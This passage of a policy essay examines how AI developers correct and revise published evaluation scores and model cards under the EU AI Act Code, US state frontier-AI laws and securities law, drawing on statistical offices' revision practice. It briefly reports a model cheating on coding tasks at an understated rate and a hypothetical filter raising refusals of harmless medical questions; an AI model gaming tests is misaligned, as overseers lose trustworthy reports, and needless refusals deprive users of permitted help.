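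Industry objected to fixed intervals while the Code was still being written. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised a requirement in the Code's second draft that companies report every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they were following them. It argued that this was "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers to "producing redundant documentation". It proposed that developers report only when they judged that a major shift in a model's risk made it necessary.

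The final Code's recitals come close to answering the paper's criticism, although they don't mention the paper. They call for regular updates so that risk management keeps up with improving capabilities. On redundancy, they state that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

The objection is weaker against the final text, which sets a 12-month interval for assessing a company's safety measures and lets a developer skip the six-monthly report if its model hasn't changed. The remaining disagreement is about who decides when a report is due. Under the paper's proposal, a developer that didn't think its model's risk had changed would never have to report, even if it was wrong.

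### Frameworks, changelogs and who sees them

A framework is a company's general plan for assessing and reducing risks across its models. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or safeguards becoming less effective, has materially undermined the framework or their compliance with it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

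Whenever a signatory updates its framework or a Model Report, it must include a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why it made the change. Many public changelogs don't meet this standard.

The public may never see these changelogs. The AI Office gets the framework and each Model Report in full, except for anything in a report that national security law requires the developer to withhold. On request, it also gets detailed descriptions of the tests and safeguards, which the developer must keep for at least ten years. Under Measure 10.2, developers need to publish only summaries of the framework and Model Reports and their updates, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive details, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

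A developer could keep excellent records of its revisions for the AI Office while leaving an old mistake in its public model card. Regulators would have the information they need, but customers and researchers would still depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

### When a modified model counts as new in the EU

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, the initial and usually most expensive stage of training, is part of the same model's life. This includes specialised training after release. A new version therefore doesn't always require a provider to start its documentation again.

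The Commission's definition of a model doesn't depend on its name, so two products with different names can be one model, and an alias such as "deepseek-chat" may refer to several models over time. A provider's duties continue after an update, so the provider must keep the existing documentation accurate for the new version.

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, that company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The new provider has to document only its modification, but it also takes on the extra duties for systemic risk if the original model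 had them.

Few companies will cross this threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. This keeps the burden on small businesses low, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Retraining a model on harmful medical advice, as in Kaplan's experiments, takes far less computation than training one from scratch. A company that did this to a large model would probably not have to provide any documentation under this test, even if the model became much less safe.

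The guidelines acknowledge that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability and that the Commission may change its approach. They aren't binding on providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### The state laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with largely the same wording on published safety information. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties in the Illinois law don't begin until 2028. New York's governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026.

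All three apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. Stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

**New and modified models.** California's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic information such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

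The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same rule. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format. This should make it easier for outsiders to compare two versions of a report without having to sort through changes in spacing and page numbers.

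None of the three laws defines a substantial modification. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out this gap in the Illinois law. Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Abraham and Bucknall criticise this kind of discretion. Large developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which limits the discretion somewhat but also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks. New York's enforcement office can issue rules to implement the law, so it may be able to define the term.

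**Changes to published frameworks.** Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The requirement to have a framework starts when the law takes effect in California and New York, and on 1 January 2028 in Illinois. Unlike the EU Code, the state laws don't require a changelog or version number, so readers may need an archived copy to see what changed.

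**False or misleading statements.** All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Catastrophic risk here covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

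Most of the errors that developers have publicly corrected would fall outside this prohibition. A wrong HealthBench score is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and Opus 4's understated rate of cheating on coding tasks is probably too weakly related to count. The misreported DNA screening scores come closest to being covered because they concern biological weapons, but Anthropic published them before any of the laws took effect.

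An honest, reasonable mistake doesn't violate these laws. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which contains the main provisions of SB 53, exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the other two states have the same exemption. A developer that repeated a score in a new card after learning that it was wrong could hardly claim good faith. It is less clear whether the exemption protects a developer that leaves the old card online. The exemption's wording suggests that courts would look at what the developer knew when it published the statement, and none of the laws expressly requires a developer to correct a statement later.

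The New York and Illinois laws set an explicit penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to correct false information in the statements they file about their company names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither law has an equivalent penalty for a wrong test result.

### Enforcement and the Illinois audits

The main penalties apply only to large developers, and only the state attorneys general can sue for them. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

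The Illinois audits may do more than the fines to expose errors. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other materials it reasonably needs, so it could compare a published risk assessment with the results behind it, which outsiders normally can't do.

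The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. This only partly solves the problem of errors that nobody else can find, because the audit covers compliance with a law about catastrophic risk and the auditor has no reason to check coding or medical scores.

In all three states, large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so the public won't receive them.

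### Correcting and updating statements to investors

Companies whose shares trade in the US also have older duties under federal securities law. Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The AI laws use different tests, which concern how a change or a statement affects safety.

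Courts distinguish between correcting a statement and updating it. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago described the duty to correct. If a company makes a factual statement that it believes, then discovers that the statement was false all along, it must correct the statement within a reasonable time.

A duty to update would apply to a statement that was reasonable when the company made it but later events made misleading. The Chicago court rejected such a duty in *Stransky*. It took the same approach in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), in which investors argued that Abbott should have amended its annual report after receiving a warning letter from the drug regulator. The letter came after Abbott filed the report, so there was nothing in the report to correct. The court added that securities law requires companies to disclose information at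 set intervals, not continuously.

The federal appeals court in New York held in *In re Time Warner* (1993) that a company may have a duty to update opinions and projections if later events make them misleading. Time Warner had announced that it was looking for partners to help reduce its debt, then began considering a share offering that would hurt existing shareholders.

This distinction closely matches the one between a score that was wrong when measured and a score that no longer describes the product. Even courts that accept a duty to update apply it mainly to statements about the future, and a dated test result describes the past. None of these cases concerned AI tests, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a model card. The duties also protect investors, so they may not cover an error that matters to a hospital but is too small to matter to shareholders.

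### The duties compared

The state penalties in this table are the maximum for large developers. The EU imposes fines for breaking the AI Act, so failing to follow the voluntary Code leads to a fine only if it also breaks the Act.

| Trigger | Deadline | Audience | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documentation goes out of date | None specified | Companies building on the model; regulators on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
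| EU Code: the justification for accepting a model's risks is materially weaker | A reasonable time, then 5 business days after internal approval | AI Office; public summary if necessary | As above |
| EU Code: a deliberate change to the model has that effect | Before the changed version is available | AI Office; public summary if necessary | As above |
| EU Code: a model among the developer's most capable has changed since its last report | At least every 6 months, with exceptions | AI Office; public summary if necessary | As above |
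| EU Code: a framework is due for assessment | 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | AI Office receives any update; public summary if necessary | As above |
| State laws: release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | Public | California: $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| State laws: material change to a framework | 30 days | Public | As above |
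| State laws: materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No deadline for correction | Anyone who receives the statement | As above |
| Illinois: annual audit, from 2028 | 30 days after the developer receives the report | Public, state agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Securities law: a material statement proves to have been false when made | A reasonable time | Investors | Damages or civil penalties |
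| Securities law: later events make a projection misleading | Depends on the court | Investors | Damages or civil penalties, where courts recognise the duty |

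## How often should results be revised, and in what form?

The laws set few deadlines for correcting test scores, so developers mostly have to choose their own. A developer can publish a card once and leave it unchanged, revise it whenever a defined event occurs, revise it on fixed dates, or keep a continuously updated page.

### Four policies

There are good reasons to freeze a model card at release. Later readers can see what the developer knew at the time, citations stay accurate, and the developer can't improve its record by re-running only the tests that went badly. But freezing a card also leaves known errors uncorrected. If Anthropic had frozen the Opus 4 card, the card would still give the model's cheating rate as 5% instead of 19%.

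Readers also tend to treat old results as current. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, not the model tested. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index, more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated a date, the gap was only 3.5 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect wrong guesses about the other papers' test dates. Developers can reduce the problem by printing the test date beside every score, not only on the cover, so that anyone who copies a table also copies the dates.

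Tying revisions to defined events means developers do the work when something has changed. The EU Code mostly takes this approach, as would the triggers Abraham and Bucknall propose. But if a card hasn't changed for eight months, readers can't tell whether nothing happened, the developer missed an event, or the developer decided that an event didn't count.

A developer that revises on fixed dates has to publish something each time, even if only a statement that nothing has changed. It also can't hold back an embarrassing correction until it has a better model to announce. But corrections have to wait for the next date, which on a quarterly schedule means an average delay of six and a half weeks after an error is found. If the developer re-runs its tests each time, it may also publish revisions that reflect only random noise. A schedule should therefore require the developer to look for reasons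 to revise, rather than to re-run every test.

A continuously updated page gives readers the latest figures at one address, but only while somebody maintains it. METR warns on its time horizons page that it may skip releases, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, has paused adding new models. Both organisations disclose these gaps on the page itself, which is essential because readers would otherwise take the top entry for the best model in existence. Another weakness is that two people who cite the same page a month apart may have seen different numbers.

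### What a revision costs

The cost of running a test varies widely. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of 40 construction-finance tasks, is near the cheap end. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a form that the proof checker Lean accepts, is much more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects cost figures for many other tests.

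| Test | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | One leading model, 40 tasks, five attempts at each | About $35–57 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | One agent, one run | Up to $2,829 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |
| AutoformBench | Nine models, 341 tasks | $125,606, or about $14,000 per model |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |
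| HAL with eight runs of each | The same models and benchmarks | About $320,000 |

These sums are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model, but many of the academics and journalists who might check its results cannot afford them. The costs are also hard to cut. On AutoformBench, 52.3% of the money went on 125 tasks that at most one of the nine models solved. A developer could save that money by dropping those tasks, but they are the most likely to show whether a new model is better than the old ones.

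Hugging Face reports that researchers have shrunk ordinary question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same rankings. For tests in which an agent takes many steps, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting partway through a task whether an agent will succeed, then stopping early, and reports substantial savings while preserving the rankings. These shortcuts seem better suited to deciding whether a model needs a re-test than to producing the published number, because any prediction error would then become an error in the model card.

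For a large developer, time is probably the tighter limit. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. These would in theory take a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic released the model, with a 244-page system card, only six weeks after Opus 4.7. An evaluator that started work on Opus 4.7 on launch day and published two weeks later would have done so a third of the way through the model's time as Anthropic's newest Opus. A quarterly revision of the Opus 4.7 results would have come out after Opus 4.8 was released.

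But models stay in use long after newer ones are released. Google Cloud gives 16 April 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.7 and 28 May 2027 for Opus 4.8, so customers can use each for at least a year. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after the date in the snapshot's name. An annual revision could therefore come out on the day the model is retired. A six-month interval would allow one revision before a model with a one-year life is retired, and a quarterly interval would allow three.

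Re-testing everything each quarter would be impractical. If a company released a model every six weeks and kept each one for a year, it would have almost nine in service and need about 35 evaluations a year. At METR's pace, that is 35 to 70 weeks of work for a single kind of test. Several teams could share the work, but they would spend most of their time measuring models that hadn't changed. Checking each quarter whether anything has changed, and re-testing only where it has, would take far less work.

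### How statistical offices revise their figures

Statistical offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they publish economic figures before all the data have arrived. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK's GDP figures, updated its revisions policy in November 2026. The policy lists the planned GDP releases for 2027 and the earliest period that each may change, so users know months ahead which figures might be revised. In June, for example, the ONS can revise quarterly figures as far back as the start of 2023, but in August it can go back only to the start of 2026. The entry for the monthly estimate due in March is "no revisions".

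The ONS reserves the word "revision" for these scheduled changes, which mostly come from better data or methods. It uses "correction" for an unplanned change that fixes an error, and labels it as such. If the error affects years for which the ONS has already reconciled its different measures of GDP, the ONS waits until the next annual accounts to correct it, because changing one figure may mean changing many others.

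Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, handles errors separately and sets deadlines for correcting them. It corrects a significant error, such as a wrong headline figure, immediately or at the next of its two daily updates, if the right data are available. It corrects all other errors too, but allows up to 30 working days. If the headline of a news release was wrong, it contacts everyone who originally received the release. AI developers could also notify users of corrections directly. Anthropic already emails affected customers before it retires a model, so it could use the same list when a correction reverses a safety ranking.

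Eurostat's policy defines a significant error as one that could damage Eurostat's reputation by affecting users' trust, a definition that would work badly for a company. An AI developer that followed it could treat an error that made its model look worse as urgent and one that made it look better as minor. The effect on readers' decisions is a better test. The Office for Statistics Regulation applied this test when it accepted that the ONS need not immediately correct errors that don't materially affect users' decisions.

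AI developers could adopt other practices more easily. Eurostat announces major revisions, such as a new classification, well in advance and, where possible, tells users how large the effect will probably be. Epoch AI similarly gave a month's warning of the FrontierMath repair. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, marks provisional figures with a "p" and changes it to an "r" when it revises them. A provisional label would have suited OpenAI's launch-day scores for GPT-6 Astra, some of which were still changing the next day. The label would need an end date, though, or companies could leave it on every score indefinitely.

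The ONS also publishes revision triangles, tables that show each successive estimate for the same period, so outsiders can check whether its early figures tend to be too high or too low. A code of practice reproduced in the *Guiding Principles* of Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, requires European statisticians to do this kind of analysis themselves. A similar table for AI evaluations would make a developer look suspicious if its corrections nearly always raised its own scores.

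GDP estimates improve as late survey returns and tax records come in, but no late data arrive about how a fixed snapshot of a model performed on a test. If the developer measured the score correctly and the test hasn't changed, there is nothing to revise, so most of the ONS's revision calendar has no equivalent in AI.

The larger difference between the ONS and AI developers is competition. The ONS doesn't lose customers when growth turns out lower than it first reported, and a regulator rules on whether it can delay correcting an error. An AI company sells the product that its scores describe, chooses which tests to publish, and decides for itself which errors matter. It therefore needs tighter rules than a statistical office, but its current rules are looser. It could at least announce the dates of its quarterly checks in advance, as the ONS does for its releases, giving exact dates at least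 four weeks ahead where possible. No developer would reveal a launch date to its rivals that early, but announcing when it will check its published results wouldn't help them.

### Formats for revisions

Readers can follow a revision only if they know exactly which result it changes. Reuel and colleagues address this with Evaluation Cards, a system released in June 2026 that gathers public results into standard records. Each score gets a path with up to five levels, from a family of tests down to the scoring rule. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A correction attached to that path would show exactly which version of MATH it applied to.

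Evaluation Cards also have a status field, which can mark a model or benchmark as deprecated or superseded. Every FrontierMath score from before the repair could carry that label. But the field is voluntary, and the system omits it if it is blank. For the median benchmark, public sources supply only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for, so many status fields will probably stay empty.

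The results in Evaluation Cards come from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public collection that can store a model's result on each question as well as its total score. This would make many revisions almost free, because anyone could re-mark the saved answers after a change to the answer key, which is impossible with only an average. Reynolds makes the more general point that an average can hide differences that a later use of the result depends on. *Every Eval Ever* estimates that repeating the runs it has collected would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For tests with secret questions, the test's owner would have to store the models' answers privately, since publishing them could reveal the questions.

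Developers could also generate part of each card automatically. Their test software already has the snapshot, harness, date and score, so it could add them to the card and the launch post and recalculate any averages. A correction would then update all of these at once. This would have corrected the average in Anthropic's Opus 4 card, if that figure was outdated, but probably not the caption that drew the wrong conclusion, because someone has to judge whether a conclusion still follows from the results.

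*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how companies can build such checks and records into their development process. Some of the systems studied block an update from going live if it fails a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origins. The review found many prototypes but much less testing in realistic conditions, so it is unclear how well the systems would work at a company that releases a model every six weeks.

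*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) proposes updating the template for model cards, using the wording of about 1.6 million cards on Hugging Face. About 754,000 of the 2.3 million models on the site had no card. Basing the template on existing cards would keep it close to what people write, but if most cards leave out the test date, the template might leave it out too.

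A machine-readable changelog would be simpler to adopt than any of these. Each entry needs the exact result, the snapshot, the old and new values, the type of change, the reason, and the dates when the developer learned of the problem and published the change. Current changelogs usually omit the first date.

The types of change need fixed definitions, because companies can otherwise choose a flattering label. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card calls the new threshold for biological and chemical weapons a clarification, while the company's own framework calls it a revision. In his view, the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, so the change weakened the policy. A changelog should also separate changes that happen together. HAL's front page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research, with a new harness and after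 some grading fixes. Only the grading fixes corrected an error, but readers of that notice can't tell how much each change contributed.

Each edition of a model card should keep a permanent web address, and the main address should always lead to the newest edition. DSIT removes some old editions from the web and supplies them on request. That may be enough for a government department that keeps records, but it is a poor model for a company because critics shouldn't have to ask the company for the evidence.

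### One model over twelve months

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron on 2 January and keeps it in service for a year. The launch card gives Heron 71% on a medical test and 60% on a coding test, or 180 of 300 questions. The company ran the same tests on a rival model, Kite, which scored 68% and 57%. Six things then happen:

- On 10 February, a reader spots a misspelt name.
- On 5 March, the company finds that it marked the medical test with a faulty answer key. The saved answers give Heron 64% and Kite 66%.
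- On 20 April, the creators of the coding test remove 30 questions that no model could have answered. Heron's score becomes 180 out of 270, or 66.7%, and Kite's becomes 63.3%.
- On 15 June, the company points the name "heron" at a new snapshot, which scores 59% on the medical test and 70.4% on the coding test. Customers can still request the January snapshot.
- On 1 September, the company's coding tool gets a better harness, which raises the new snapshot's coding score to 78.1%.
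- On 10 November, the company tightens a safety filter. The share of harmless medical questions that Heron refuses rises from 2% to 6%.

A company that freezes its card publishes nothing after January. The table shows what the other three policies would produce.

| Event | Revise on events | Revise each quarter | Continuous page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name | New spelling and a log entry within days | The same, on 1 April | New spelling the same day |
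| Wrong medical scores | Right scores on 6 March, with the old ones beside them | The same, on 1 April | Right scores on 6 March |
| Repaired coding test | Added rows for version 2 within days | The same, on 1 July | Version 2 scores replace version 1 within days |
| New snapshot | Added rows on 15 June | The same, on 1 July | June scores replace January scores on 15 June |
| Better harness | Added row on 15 September, after two weeks of tests | The same, on 1 October | New score replaces the old one on 15 September |
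| Stricter filter | Added row on 10 November | The same, on 1 January | New refusal rate on 10 November |

The company chooses the dates of the last three changes, so it can test the new snapshot and filter before customers get them. For the harness, this example assumes that the company started testing on the day of release.

A hospital that chooses between the two models on 20 March sees Heron ahead by 71% to 68% if the company freezes the card or revises it quarterly. Under the other two policies, it sees Kite ahead by 66% to 64%.

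By 20 June, the frozen card is wrong for anyone who uses the name "heron", because it gives 71% for a model that now scores 59%. The quarterly card gives 64%, which is the score of a different snapshot. The continuous page gives 59%, which is correct for most customers, but a hospital that stayed with the January snapshot can no longer find its score there. Only the event-driven card gives both the current score and the January snapshot's score.

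In December, an auditor asks what the hospital knew when it bought Heron in February. The auditor can find the full answer in the frozen card, and also in the event-driven and quarterly cards, because they keep the old values. With the continuous page, the auditor can find it only if somebody saved a copy.

The event-driven policy does best here, partly because the example assumes that the company noticed the faulty answer key. If it hadn't, the event-driven card would have stayed at 71% and looked like a card with no errors. A quarterly check in which staff re-marked a sample of saved answers would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake by 1 April. It is therefore attractive to combine deadlines for defined events with a quarterly check on announced dates and a permanent copy of every edition. The company can still offer a page of current scores if it draws them from the same records.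 Heron would need little extra testing, because only the new snapshot, the harness and the filter require new runs.

The company could then publish Heron's history in a table like the ONS's revision triangles, showing the figures as they stood on each date.

| Result | 2 January | 1 April | 1 July | 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January snapshot, medical test | 71% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| January snapshot, coding test version 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
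| January snapshot, coding test version 2 | – | – | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| June snapshot, medical test | – | – | 59% | 59% |
| June snapshot, coding test version 2, old harness | – | – | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| June snapshot, coding test version 2, new harness | – | – | – | 78.1% |

The developer changes a number in an existing row only if it was wrong, and adds a new row for every other event. Heron's best coding score rose by 18 points between January and October. The table shows that less than 4 of those points came from a better model, and some of that gain may be noise. The rest came from the repaired test and the new harness.

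### Setting the rule in advance, for rivals too

The company should publish its revision rule with the launch card, before it knows how any score will change. Otherwise, at each event, it could decide what to publish after seeing the result. In September, for example, it could try the new harness on five tests and add rows only for the three that improved. A rule requiring new rows for every affected test in the card whenever the default harness changes would prevent this. The rule should also set deadlines and the number of runs. Evaluation Cards don't record such commitments, which Reuel and colleagues leave to preregistration, where researchers file their plans publicly before they collect results. A dated page at a permanent address would also work. The company could still change the rule later, but only for future events.

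The same rule should cover every model in the company's tables. The faulty answer key raised both medical scores, so correcting only Kite's would have left Heron ahead by 71% to 66%. Correcting only Heron's would have been unfair to Heron, because it would have trailed by 68% to 64% when the correct scores were 66% and 64%. Honest companies are unlikely to do either on purpose, but they can easily forget that a mistake in their own tests also affected a rival's score.

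The harness is harder to handle fairly. Heron's new score is almost 15 points above Kite's existing coding score of 63.3%. If Kite would score 74% with an equally good harness, the true lead is about 4 points. The company may not know how to get the best results from Kite, so it should ask Kite's developer which settings to use and publish those settings.

Equal treatment makes revisions more expensive because, as *EarlyEval* points out, a team has to repeat its tests for every model it compares. AutoformBench costs an average of about $14,000 per model, so adding four rivals to a re-run would raise the cost to about $70,000. A company that wants to advertise its lead can reasonably pay that. If it won't pay, it should leave the rivals' cells in the new row blank.

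Scores copied from a rival's model card need a different rule, because the company has no saved answers to regrade. When the rival corrects its card, the company should update its copy by the same deadline it sets for its own errors. If changelogs were machine-readable, a short program could check each rival's log daily and flag any copied score that had changed.
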